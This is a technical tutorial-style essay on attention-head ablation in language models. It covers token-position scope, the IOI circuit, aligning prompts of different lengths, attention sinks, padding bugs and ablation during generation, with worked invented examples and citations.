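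Ablating a head only at the final position replaces $h_T$ and leaves the head's outputs at earlier positions unchanged, so it misses any effect those outputs have on the prediction through later attention layers. A head that matters only at earlier positions will score about zero, even if the model depends on it heavily.

Ablating a head only at the final position can miss part of its effect, and how much it misses depends on the layer. For a last-layer head, final-position and all-position ablation have exactly the same effect on the final prediction, because no later head can move its outputs from earlier positions to the final one. For a first-layer head, attention in any later layer can do this. Final-position sweeps therefore tend to favour late layers, which may partly explain why late heads dominate a ranking.

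Ablating a head at all positions covers both routes, but it combines the effects of everything the head does into one number. For example, a head might signal a repeated name at one position and do something unrelated at the next comma, and the ablation removes both.

### Why the effects of single positions need not add up

Let $m(h_1, \dots, h_T)$ be the metric as a function of one head's outputs at all positions, with the rest of the model free to respond to them. Let $\tilde h_i$ be the replacement at position $i$. The single-position and all-position effects are

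$$E_i = m(h_1, \dots, h_i, \dots, h_T) - m(h_1, \dots, \tilde h_i, \dots, h_T)$$

$$E_{\text{all}} = m(h_1, \dots, h_T) - m(\tilde h_1, \dots, \tilde h_T)$$

If each position contributed separately to the metric, the effect of ablating all positions, $E_{\text{all}}$, would equal the sum of the single-position effects $E_i$. But later components often combine signals from several positions, and then $E_{\text{all}}$ can be larger or smaller than the sum.

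In an invented example, a head has outputs $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ at three token positions, the third being the final one. Each output is a single number, 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. The table shows what happens under three metrics, each representing a different way the rest of the model might use the head.

| Metric | Intact value | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $E_3$ | Sum of single effects | $E_{\text{all}}$ |
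|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a_3 + 3\max(a_1, a_2)$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| $2a_3 + 3\min(a_1, a_2)$ | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| $2a_3 - 2a_1$ | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the maximum, a later component needs only one of the signals from positions 1 and 2. Ablating one position leaves the maximum unchanged because the other signal is still there, so the single effects add up to only 2 of the 5 points. With the minimum, the later component needs both signals. Ablating either position removes the full 3 points, so the sum of the single effects includes that loss twice.

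These two heads have the same final-position effect (2) and the same all-position effect (5), so running both of the usual sweeps wouldn't distinguish them, even though the model uses them in opposite ways.

The third head's effects are additive, but its positive effect at position 3 cancels its negative effect at position 1, so all-position ablation gives it a score of 0. An ordinary head that adds 1 at the final position and does nothing elsewhere scores 1 under either method. The third head therefore ranks above the ordinary head under final-position ablation, where it scores 2, but below it under all-position ablation.

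Ablating the positions one after another and recording each drop always divides $E_{\text{all}}$ among them, but the split depends on the order. For the head with the maximum, the order 1, 2, 3 gives drops of 0, 3 and 2, totaling 5. Starting with position 2 instead assigns the drop of 3 to position 1. So a description of this head's importance at position 1 is incomplete unless it specifies the state of the other positions.

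### Where the IOI heads act

The GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 has heads at S2, END and S1+1, the word after S1 ("and" in the sentence about John and Mary).

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Final-position sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | S1+1 | S1 | Misses it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | S2 | S1 | Misses it |
| Induction | 4 | S2 | S1+1 | Misses it |
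| S-Inhibition | 4 | END | S2 | Can detect it |
| Name Mover | 3 | END | IO | Can detect it |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | END | IO | Can detect it |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | END | Mostly IO | Often a small effect |

The Previous Token Heads mark "and" as the word that follows "John". At S2, the Induction Heads attend to "and" because it follows an earlier "John", and so detect the repeated name. The Duplicate Token Heads also detect it, by attending directly to S1.

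A final-position sweep would miss nine of the 26 heads, the ones that detect the repeated name. The experimenter would find that the S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from "John" but not how the model identified "John" as the name to avoid. The Backup Name Mover Heads work at END but contribute little while the Name Mover Heads are intact, so ablating heads one at a time may miss them whether the ablation covers all positions or only one.

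The S-Inhibition Heads also show that acting at the final position is different from acting on the logits directly. Ablating them at END captures their influence on the Name Mover Heads, which recompute their attention after the ablation. Measuring only each head's direct contribution to the logits would largely miss this influence.

All-position ablation can detect the nine earlier heads, but their scores may include effects unrelated to names. A Duplicate Token Head attends to earlier copies of whatever token it is processing. The word "to" also occurs twice in the example, so the head presumably signals a repeat at END as well as at S2. All-position ablation removes both signals, though only the one at S2 belongs to the circuit. In tests of the whole circuit, Miller and colleagues also got consistently lower faithfulness when their ablations didn't distinguish between token positions.

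Nanda mapped the path through GPT-2 small differently, by patching the entire residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. Using his pair of prompts that differ only in the name at S2, he ran the model on the altered prompt and restored activations from the original. In the early layers, restoring S2 brought back the original answer. The information moved to END during layers 7 and 8, and after that restoring END brought back the answer instead. The positions in between mattered little. This fits the circuit, since the S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8.

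The same experiment shows that the matched prompt can limit which positions an ablation affects, because counterfactual ablation "at all positions" changes activations only from the first changed word onwards. Nanda's two prompts are identical up to S2. In this kind of transformer, the activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones, so all activations before S2 are identical as well, and swapping them changes nothing. With this pair of prompts, a Previous Token Head has an effect of exactly zero at S1+1, even if the experimenter patches every position. The three-name prompts of Wang and colleagues change the name at S1, so they also change the head's output at S1+1.

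### Facts and arithmetic

Meng and colleagues found a similar division in 2022 when they used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL one position at a time. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, restoring MLP blocks in the middle layers mattered most at "Tower", the last token of the subject, while at "of", the last token of the prompt, restoring attention in later layers mattered most. They concluded that the MLP blocks retrieve information about the subject as the model processes its name, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the prompt.

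On this account, whether MLP blocks or attention matter more for recalling the fact depends on the token position. A sweep at the final position alone would make attention look more important and would not show where the information came from. Attention at the last position also stood out in Li and Janson's version of the tracing, which supports the second half of the account more than the first.

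*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies how Gemma-2 9B does off-by-one addition. The prompt contains worked examples whose answers are one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model should continue "3+3=" with 7. The matched prompt has ordinary sums, so its answer is 6. Ye and colleagues used path patching, in which they replaced a head's output with its output on the matched prompt and let the change reach only one chosen target.

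Ye and colleagues first targeted the logits, which tests each head's direct effect on the output at the final position. Ten heads changed the logit difference by more than 2% of the gap between the two prompts. Four of these, in the last two layers, seem to combine information from several sources. The other six attend from the last "=" to the answers in the worked examples. Ye and colleagues call these six "function induction heads" because they appear to carry the "+1" rule.

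Ye and colleagues next targeted the value inputs of the function induction heads and found eight more heads. These heads attend from each example's answer, such as the 3 in "1+1=3", to the "=" just before it. The researchers suggest that the heads register the mismatch between the answer the model predicted and the one it was given.

So eight of the circuit's 18 heads contribute to this task before the final position, and a sweep of only that position would miss them. But they matter to the task. When Ye and colleagues removed all eight at once, the model went back to favouring the ordinary sum, as it did when they removed the six function induction heads.

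Patching by layer and position agreed with this. Layers 32, 36 and 39 stood out at the last "=", and layers 35 and 38 at the example answers. However, the search used prompts with only four examples, on which Gemma gave the off-by-one answer 33% of the time. With 16 examples, the rate was 86%, and it fell to zero when Ye and colleagues ablated the six function induction heads.

### One study with two scopes

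In the studies discussed so far, the position at which a head acts was part of the finding. The ablated positions can also differ between two measurements in the same paper, which makes the results harder to compare. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) ablated heads at the last position when measuring performance on few-shot tasks, where the prompt includes a few solved examples, but at every position when measuring loss on ordinary text.

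The study tests whether a model that reuses its layers relies more on the context in its prompt. The main comparison has three models, each 36 layers deep when finished. The baseline, with about 3 billion parameters, trains all 36 layers from the start. The grown model begins with four layers and repeatedly duplicates the middle four, after which the copies train independently. The looped model runs one block of eight layers twice in every forward pass, so it has 28 distinct layers. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

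Kapl and colleagues compared induction heads with function-vector heads. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which helps the model continue a repeated pattern. To find them, the researchers gave the model random sequences that repeat once and measured how much each head attended to the correct token. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the solved examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced a head's output at the last position with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

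They then excluded the top 2% of heads of the other kind from each ranking and ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's 576 heads in order of each score. The total of 576 counts a head in the looped block once for each time the model runs it.

| | Few-shot tasks | Text loss |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 19 tasks with ten solved examples per prompt | 10,000 long web documents |
| Positions ablated | The last one, at the end of the prompt and at each generation step | All |
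| Replacement | Mean last-position output on prompts from 29 other tasks | Mean output on natural text |
| Metric | F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one | Loss at each position, and the fall in loss from about position 50 to about position 500 |

In all three models, ablating function-vector heads hurt performance on few-shot tasks more than ablating induction heads did, but ablating induction heads did more to reduce the fall in loss on text. When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the heads, ablating induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the baseline on both measures.

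The results by position come from ablating 51 heads, or 9% of the total. Near the start of a document, after the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads raised the loss more than ablating induction heads. The effect of ablating function-vector heads then largely levelled off, while the effect of ablating induction heads kept growing over the 4,096-token context. The induction effect eventually became larger in the grown and looped models but stayed smaller in the baseline.

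Each test uses the same positions, material and metric for all three models, so comparisons between them within a test are fair. The main conclusion, that grown and looped models depend more on induction heads, is based on such comparisons. However, Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

The two tests differ in too many ways to show that function-vector heads handle few-shot tasks and induction heads handle ordinary text. The few-shot test left every head's output intact throughout the ten solved examples. If an induction head contributes there, as the earlier heads in Gemma do, the ablation did not remove that contribution. The function-vector heads had also been selected for their effect at the last position, which gave them an advantage in a last-position test. In addition, F1 and loss have no common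 scale, and the replacement values came from different material.

Repeating the few-shot test with ablation at all token positions would show how much of the contrast is due to which positions are ablated. The replacement values would have to be averages over few-shot prompts to keep the other differences from affecting the result.

There are also two possible explanations for why the induction effect grows with position. One is that later tokens have more text before them, so an induction head has more chances to find a useful repetition. The other is that damage builds up, since by position 4,000 the ablation has overwritten 4,000 outputs of each head, compared with 50 by position 50. The effect levels off for function-vector heads, which suggests that damage doesn't build up for every set of heads and makes the first explanation more likely. Ablating only the position where the model makes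 each prediction would test this, but it would require a separate run for every position measured.

Even within the text test, the baseline result depends on the metric. Induction heads matter more for the fall in loss, but function-vector heads matter more for the loss itself at later positions. Both can be true because the fall in loss is the difference between the losses at an earlier and a later position. Suppose ablating function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.5 at both position 50 and position 500, while ablating induction heads raises it by 0.1 and 0.4 (invented numbers). Ablating function-vector heads then does more harm at both positions but leaves the fall in loss unchanged, while ablating induction heads reduces the fall by 0.3.

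### Ranking at one position and ablating at all of them

Some researchers rank heads by what they do at the final token position, then test the ranking by ablating heads at every position. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, using 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers asked whether the heads whose outputs most resemble human brain recordings on the same task are also the ones the models need. They ranked all the heads by several scores and set increasing numbers of them to zero.

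Zeroing the heads with the highest function-vector scores lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than zeroing the same number of random heads. For the most brain-like heads, the largest such difference was 12.8 points. Both figures come from ablating the heads at all token positions, so comparing them is fair.

Both scores use only a head's output at the final position. The brain score compares that output with the recordings, and the function-vector score estimates the effect of changing it. Pinier and colleagues point out that the function-vector score and the zeroing test involve different interventions, because the first restores a single head on a corrupted prompt and the second removes many heads on intact prompts. The two also differ in the token positions they cover. This may help explain why removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15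 of the 17 models, even though the brain score had almost no correlation with the function-vector score across heads (0.017 on average).

Perhaps some brain-like heads contribute at earlier positions, where the function-vector score would miss their effect. The result could also come from replacing outputs with zeros, or from removing many heads at once. Zeroing the same sets of heads at only the final position would help distinguish these explanations.

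All-position ablation is most persuasive when it does little damage. Pinier and colleagues also identified "novelty heads", which at the final position attend mostly to the odd item out, such as the B in AAABAAA. Removing these heads at every position never did more than 0.3 percentage points more damage than removing random heads, and usually did less. The same result from ablating only the final position would not have ruled out that they matter earlier in the prompt. After the all-position test, they could still matter more than random heads mainly if their helpful and harmful effects cancel out.

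### Choosing a scope and counting the cost

The easiest way to measure the compute a sweep needs is to count forward passes, which are complete runs of the model on a prompt. The figures below are for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and the fourteen-token example. They all use the same unablated run as a baseline.

| Sweep | Question it answers | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | What does each head contribute where the model makes its prediction? | 144 |
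| One earlier position | What does each head contribute from that position? | 144 |
| All positions | How much does the prediction depend on the head overall? | 144 |
| Full grid of heads by positions | Where in the prompt does each head have an effect? | 2,016 |

Ablating a head at all token positions tests whether the model needs it for a task, while ablating it only at the final position tests its role in the last steps of the computation, such as writing the answer. If a paper reports only a final-position sweep, a low score shouldn't count as evidence that the head is unimportant.

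A full grid is worth computing when the experimenter wants to describe a circuit by position, or explain why a head's final-position and all-position scores differ. It is practical for short prompts and small models. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models Pinier and colleagues tested, has 5,120 heads, so a grid for a single 100-token prompt would take 512,000 forward passes.

Nanda mentions a faster method, which is to patch each head at all positions first and then split only the important heads by position. If the first stage selects 20 heads of GPT-2 small, the total is 144 + 20 × 14 = 424 passes instead of 2,016. However, a head whose effects at different positions cancel, like the third one in the invented example, scores zero in the first stage and never reaches the second. Adding a final-position sweep to the first stage takes another 144 passes and would detect that head, but not one whose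 effects cancel between two earlier positions.

When the prompts share a structure, the experimenter can also group positions by their role. For IOI, five groups (S1, S1+1, S2, END and everything else) take 720 passes and include every position where a class of circuit heads acts. This works well only if the groups are right, and in a new task nobody knows in advance which words matter. The group for everything else helps catch mistakes, because a large effect there means that an important position lacks its own group.

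Even a full grid can miss interactions between positions. The invented head with the maximum scores zero at positions 1 and 2 separately, and only ablating both shows that the model needs one of them. A grid should therefore come with an all-position sweep, which adds 144 passes to the 2,016. The difference $E_{\text{all}} - \sum_i E_i$ is 3 for the head with the maximum, where one position can stand in for another, and −3 for the head with the minimum, where the model needs both. A difference near zero is less conclusive, since a head could have both kinds of interaction and the two could cancel out.

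For large models, attribution patching can estimate the effect of patching every head at every position from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda calculates that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes about 30,000 times less compute than running each patch separately. Because the estimate is linear, its scores for separate positions add up to its all-position score, so it can't detect when one position compensates for the ablation of another. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest-scoring results with real patching. Ablating the selected heads at several positions together during this check can also find interactions that the linear estimate misses.

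## Sequences of different lengths, first tokens, padding and generated text

An experimenter who ablates a head at S2, the second occurrence of the subject's name, must first find S2 in every prompt. Mean and resample ablation also require matching positions across prompts, even when they cover all positions, because both use outputs from other prompts. Position 7, for example, holds the same kind of word in each prompt only if the prompts share a template.

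The table shows four IOI prompts. The last three come from *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a way to line up prompts of different lengths.

| Prompt | Tokens | Position 7 | S1 | S2 | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 14 | the | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| B. Then, Kimberly and Michelle had a long argument. Afterwards Kimberly said to | 14 | a | 3 | 12 | 14 |
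| C. Then, Jessica and Elizabeth went to the office. Jessica gave a drink to | 15 | to | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| D. Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to | 15 | a | 3 | 13 | 15 |

Sorting prompts by length doesn't solve the problem. Prompts A and B both have 14 tokens, but S2 is at position 10 in one and position 12 in the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head outputs 4 in some direction at the third name of every prompt, whether or not that name is a repeat, and 0 everywhere else. Mean ablation should leave this output unchanged, because it doesn't vary between prompts. But positions 10, 11, 12 and 13 each hold the third name in only one of the four prompts, so the average at each is 1. Mean ablation by position therefore lowers the output at the third name from 4 to 1 and raises it from 0 to 1 at three positions that have no name. If later layers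 use this signal, the head will look important. Averaging the output at the third name, wherever it occurs, gives 4, so the ablation has no effect.

Resampling has a similar problem. Ablating prompt A with activations from B, C or D replaces the head's output at "John" in position 10 with its output at a full stop or a comma.

### Four ways to line prompts up

| Method | What lines up | Main weakness |
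|---|---|---|
| Identical templates | Every position | Needs artificial prompts that the tokenizer splits in the same way |
| Hand-labelled roles | A few chosen words | The other words have no counterpart |
| One mean pooled over positions | Nothing | Mixes outputs from very different kinds of token |
| Labelled spans | Every word, in groups | The groups must come in the same order in every prompt |

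In the first method, which Haklay and colleagues call full alignment, all the prompts come from one template and have the same number of tokens, so each position has the same role in every prompt. Their example is a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Whether the method works for a task depends on the tokenizer as well as the template. GPT-2 splits these years into two pairs of digits and gets all the prompts right. Llama-3-8B splits a year into three digits and one digit, so a prompt that ends in two digits is unlike its usual input, and its accuracy is zero. If there are only a few templates, the experimenter can use them all by computing separate averages for each.

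Labelling token roles by hand aligns prompts only partially. Wang and colleagues labelled five single-token roles (IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and END) that exist in all 15 of their IOI templates. These were enough to describe their circuit, but the words between them still need some other alignment rule. The same role can also fall on different words. S1+1 is "and" if the subject comes first, as in prompt A, but "went" if the sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store". A head that responds to "and" will have different outputs in these two cases, and its average over both orders will differ from its output for either one.

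Pooled mean ablation avoids the alignment problem by replacing a head's output at every position with its average over all positions of all prompts. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applies this method to Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. When Khan and colleagues swapped the names between descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya often followed the name and ignored the description. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its mean over all token positions of 80 questions.

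The inputs average 101 tokens, and only one token per option is a marker. The pooled mean therefore mostly reflects what a head does at ordinary words, although the model's decision depends on the markers. As a check, Khan and colleagues repeated one test with zero ablation. On two question sets they had not used to choose the heads, the model followed the swapped name 75.0% of the time before ablation. Ablating the ten highest-ranked heads lowered this to 66.9% with the pooled mean and 65.0% with zeros.

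This agreement suggests that the result depends little on which of those two values is used. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because zeros and a pooled mean can both remove a constant output that a head produces only at markers. Repeating the test with a mean computed over markers alone, and substituted only there, would show whether such outputs matter.

The same paper shows that requiring exact alignment can leave some tokens unpatched. In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues copied activations from the original prompt into the prompt with swapped names, one token role at a time. The descriptions were identical in the two runs, so their tokens lined up exactly, but the names lined up only if the old and new name had the same number of tokens. The researchers patched only the names that lined up, which covered 86% of the options. Restoring the name tokens after layer 8 recovered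 0.91 of the lost margin for the correct option on one group of questions and 0.88 on the other. Patching the markers and descriptions along with the names at that layer did no better, at 0.91 and 0.87. The names they couldn't patch may account for much of the remainder.

### Rules for prompts of unequal length

Li and Janson faced this problem when they compared ablation methods on IOI, and an appendix to their paper gives a rule for each method. They put the same padding token before every prompt at position 0, so the words of the prompt start at position 1.

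In this setup, zero ablation writes zeros at every position except position 0. That position always holds the same padding token, so a head's output there can't carry any information about the prompt.

For mean ablation, they compute a separate average at each position over 20,000 prompts. This breaks down towards the end of the longest prompts, because few prompts reach that far. If a single prompt has 20 tokens and all the others are shorter, the "average" at position 20 is simply that prompt's own output. Writing it back changes nothing, and it does so at the position where the model makes its prediction. Li and Janson therefore take the length $m$ of the shortest prompt and use per-position means only before $m$. From $m$ onwards they use one pooled mean:

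$$\mu_m = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h(X)_S \mid S \ge m\,\big]$$

Here $S$ is a randomly chosen position. Optimal ablation follows the same scheme, with one trained constant for each position before $m$ and a single trained constant for all positions from $m$ on.

The pooled part is a compromise. For the four prompts in the table, $m$ is 14, and the pooled mean averages six outputs: four from END, one from "drink" in prompt C and one from "said" in prompt D. Suppose a head outputs 3 at END in every prompt and 0 elsewhere. The pooled mean is 2, so the ablation removes a third of the head's output at END, even though that output never varies. If some prompts were much longer than others, END would make up a smaller share of the pool and the ablation would remove more.

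For resampling, if the second prompt is at least as long as the first, Li and Janson use its activations from position 1 up to the length of the first. If it is shorter, they add padding tokens to its left until the lengths match. The first rule aligns the beginnings of the prompts, while the second aligns their ends. For example, giving A activations from D replaces the head's output at A's final word with its output at "said", the second-to-last word of D. When D receives activations from A, the final words match but the beginnings are one position apart.

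A head that is active only at END may therefore score higher on short prompts than on long ones only because of their lengths. Li and Janson also tried taking the last tokens of a longer prompt and padding a shorter one on the right. No such rule can align both ends of two prompts with different lengths, so it makes sense to align the end where the heads under study are active.

In their circuit tests, Li and Janson gave each component a single shared constant and substituted it at every position except 0. They started training the constant from the component's mean over positions after 9, because the model's encodings of early positions can have odd effects. They consider this independence from position an important advantage of optimal ablation, since ordinary text rarely comes in matching templates. However, the constant can't preserve anything a component normally does only at one kind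 of word.

### Labelled spans

Haklay and colleagues divide every prompt in a dataset into the same ordered list of spans, called the schema. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens with a shared role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the Subject span is "war". In a prompt about the Black Plague, the Subject span has two tokens but keeps the same place in the schema.

They use spans to combine importance scores for edges, the connections between components. With $k$ spans, they build an abstract version of the model's computation in which each span counts as one position. An abstract edge $e$ runs from component $u$ in span $s_1$ to component $v$ in span $s_2$. For a particular prompt $x$, it stands for all the real edges between tokens of those spans:

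$$f_x(e) = \{(u_i, v_j) : i \in s_1,\ j \in s_2\}$$

If $g_x(u_i, v_j)$ is the importance score of one of these real edges on prompt $x$, the abstract edge's score is

$$G(e) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{(u_i, v_j) \in f_x(e)} g_x(u_i, v_j)\Big]$$

The sum adds the scores within a prompt, and the expectation averages these totals over the prompts in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. In an invented example, an edge from the Subject span to the last token scores 6 for "war" in one prompt. In another prompt it scores 2 for "Black" and 5 for "Plague", a total of 7. The abstract edge then scores 6.5, the average of 6 and 7. Because scores are added within a span, a long span can outrank a short one through length alone. For example, ten tokens that score 0.5 each total 5, which is more than a single token that scores 4.

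To test a circuit, Haklay and colleagues keep all the real edges in each prompt that correspond to the circuit's abstract edges, and ablate the rest. The circuit's size therefore varies between prompts, and they report the average.

An experimenter could also use spans to line up replacement values, by averaging a head's output over all tokens with the same span label and using that average as the replacement at each of them. This is the same as averaging by role if every span has one token, and the same as a pooled mean if one span covers the whole prompt. Schemas in between pool the tokens within each span, so the preposition, article, noun and comma in "to the store," would all get the same vector.

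The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, because information in these models flows only from earlier to later tokens. IOI prompts break this rule, since the indirect object comes first in some and second in others. Haklay and colleagues therefore split the prompts into two datasets with separate schemas. Putting both names in a single span would have kept one dataset but mixed the signals from the two names.

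Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues automated it with a four-step procedure that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

1. Claude reads three groups of five prompts and writes a schema for each group.
2. It reads all 15 prompts and merges the three schemas into one.
3. It applies the merged schema to the 15 prompts, with up to three attempts at each. If it fails on 20% or more of them, the process starts again.
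4. It applies the schema to the full dataset. The run counts as a success if at least 90% of the prompts get a valid division, and the researchers drop the others.

A division is valid if it contains all the schema's spans in the right order, adds no others and assigns every token to exactly one span. A program can check this, but not whether the labels make sense. To check the labels, a person applied the same schemas by hand, and Haklay and colleagues measured how many spans matched. Agreement ranged from 81.5% to 100% across tasks and models. It was lowest for IOI prompts, where 95.1% of the divisions were valid, so passing the automatic check doesn't guarantee correct labels. Wrong labels stay in the dataset because the researchers had no general way to filter them out.

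The share of valid divisions also varied between runs. On one IOI dataset, it was 48.1% in one run and 92.4% in the next. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet the thresholds at all. Newer models would probably do better, but it is still worth reading a sample of the labelled prompts.

The schemas improved when Claude also received a list of the tokens that mattered most to the model under study. Haklay and colleagues found these tokens by multiplying each token's embedding by the gradient of the metric, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to that token. In the task about years, Claude had put all four digits of the starting year into one span. With the list, it separated the last two digits, on which the answer depends, as in the human-written schema. Circuits built on the improved schemas were about as faithful as those built on the human-written ones.

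### Why the first position needs its own rule

In GPT-style models, the first position has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every head there gives the first token an attention weight of 1. If all the prompts begin with the same token, each head's output at that position is the same in all of them.

The first position also has an unusual influence on the rest of the prompt. A head's attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put most of it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Li and Janson mention this pattern when they explain why they leave position 0 unchanged, which they regard as part of the model's architecture.

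In many models, a few of the numbers in the residual stream at the first position are also far larger than those at other positions. Heads read the residual stream after normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. If one or two numbers dominate a vector, the rescaled vector points in almost the same direction whatever the other numbers are, which gives later heads a stable target to attend to. An ablation that removes the large numbers can disturb attention throughout the prompt, and the component that wrote them will appear important for almost every task.

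For example, a hypothetical head might output 50 along one direction at the first position and 1 at each of nine others, on every prompt. The pooled mean is $(50 + 9 \times 1)/10 = 5.9$, a value the head never outputs at any position.

| Replacement | First position | Each of the nine others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Zero, first position untouched | 50 | 0 |
| One mean over all ten positions | 5.9 | 5.9 |
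| One mean over the nine, first position untouched | 50 | 1 |
| A separate mean for each position | 50 | 1 |

The head carries no information about the prompt, and the last two methods correctly leave its output unchanged. The pooled mean cuts the output by 44.1 at the first position and raises it almost sixfold everywhere else. The error depends on prompt length, because the pooled mean over $n$ positions is $1 + 49/n$. In a 100-token prompt it is 1.49, which is close to the normal output at later positions but still 48.51 too low at the first.

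Leaving the first position unablated is safe only if the first token is always the same. Without a constant token in front, prompt A begins with "When" and the other three with "Then", so a head's output there can differ between them and preserve some information about the template. Skipping the first position also hides the importance of a component that mainly sets up the attention sink. To study that effect, an experimenter has to ablate the first position and report the result separately.

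### Padding, masks and position numbers

Researchers usually run many prompts in a batch, which is a rectangular array with one row per prompt. Padding tokens on the left or right fill out the rows of shorter prompts. An attention mask keeps the model from attending to the padding, and position indices give each real token's place in its prompt.

Suppose prompts A and D share a batch with 15 columns, numbered 0 to 14. With padding on the right, prompt A fills columns 0 to 13 and column 14 is padding. The Python index −1, which selects the last column, then gives the final word of D but the padding of A. With padding on the left, −1 gives the final word of both prompts, but S2 in prompt A moves from column 9 to column 10, and column 0 holds padding instead of A's first token.

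A missing attention mask does little harm to GPT-style models when the padding is on the right, because real tokens can't attend to padding that comes after them. When the padding is on the left, every real token can attend to it, so the mask is needed. In a model such as Laya, where tokens attend in both directions, the mask is needed whichever side the padding is on. Wrong position indices are most harmful in models like GPT-2, which learned a separate vector for each position. Llama and Qwen models encode the distance between tokens, so shifting every position in a prompt by one has little effect on them.

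| Mistake | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Using index −1 to ablate with right padding | The effect is exactly zero on all but the longest prompts | Print the token at the chosen column of every row |
| Using index −1 to read the answer with right padding | Accuracy is poor on shorter prompts even without ablation | Compare accuracy for short and long prompts |
| No attention mask with left padding | A prompt's logits depend on which other prompts are in its batch | Run each prompt alone and compare its logits |
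| Wrong position indices with left padding | The same, mostly in models like GPT-2 | Print the index of the first real token, which should be 0 |
| Including padding in a mean | The mean changes with the batch size | Recompute it with one prompt per batch |
| Treating column 0 as the first token with left padding | Zero ablation does much more damage to shorter prompts | Print the first token that the code leaves untouched |
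| Forgetting a token that the software adds in front | Every ablation lands one word too early | Print the tokens together with their column numbers |

The first mistake is to overwrite only padding. The average effect is then near zero, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the head is unimportant. Plotting the effect against prompt length reveals the error.

Khan and colleagues tested their code in two ways that other ablation studies could reuse. They compared its logits with those of the unmodified model on 48 questions, and the largest difference was 0.00006. They also replaced a layer's activations with the same layer's own activations, which should change nothing, and the difference was exactly 0. The second test can't detect a wrong token position, because writing a value back where it came from changes nothing at any position, so researchers still need to print the selected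 tokens.

### Ablation while the model generates text

When a model generates an answer, it first processes the whole prompt in one pass, which produces the first token of the answer. Each later step processes only the newest token and produces the next one. To avoid repeating work, the model stores each head's key and value vectors for every position it has processed in a key-value cache. Later positions use a position's key to compute how much attention to give it.

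Ablating a head during the prompt pass changes the residual stream at the prompt's positions. Heads in later layers compute their keys and values from that stream, so the cache stores altered keys and values. Every generation step then uses them, even if the experimenter turns the ablation off after the prompt pass. Ablating the head only during generation leaves the prompt's cached keys and values unchanged.

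| Where the head is ablated | First token of the answer | Cached vectors from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt only | Can change | Altered in later layers |
| Generated tokens only | Cannot change | Intact |
| Last prompt position and generated tokens | Can change | Altered at the last position only |
| Whole prompt and generated tokens | Can change | Altered in later layers |

The scope in the second row can give misleading results on tasks with short answers. The prompt pass produces the first token of the answer, so an ablation that starts with the generated tokens has no effect on a one-token answer. The scope in the third row, which Kapl and colleagues used for their few-shot tasks, avoids this problem.

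Two common bugs also involve the cache. In each later step, the array of outputs has only one column, so index 0 and index −1 both refer to the newest token. Code that always leaves index 0 untouched to protect the first position will then skip every generated token, so the ablation affects the prompt and then seems to stop. The second bug arises when the software runs without a cache and reprocesses the whole text at every step. An ablation meant only for the generated tokens may then cover the prompt as well. Running the same ablation with and without the cache should give the same text, apart from rounding differences, and any larger discrepancy points to one of these bugs.

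Comparing generated answers position by position brings back the alignment problem. Once the ablated model generates a different token from the original model, the twentieth tokens of the two answers may be unrelated. The experimenter can avoid this by giving both models the same fixed answer and measuring the probability of each token in it. This shows where in the answer the head matters, but not whether the ablated model would have recovered from an early mistake.

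Researchers can use some tokens to find important heads and then ablate those heads at different tokens. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, looked for heads that specialise in functions such as retrieval, logic and calculation. They split 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one of eight functions. A language model picked the five most important tokens in each generated answer. The researchers averaged each head's output over those tokens, trained a classifier to predict the function from the averages, and ranked the heads by how much they contributed to its predictions.

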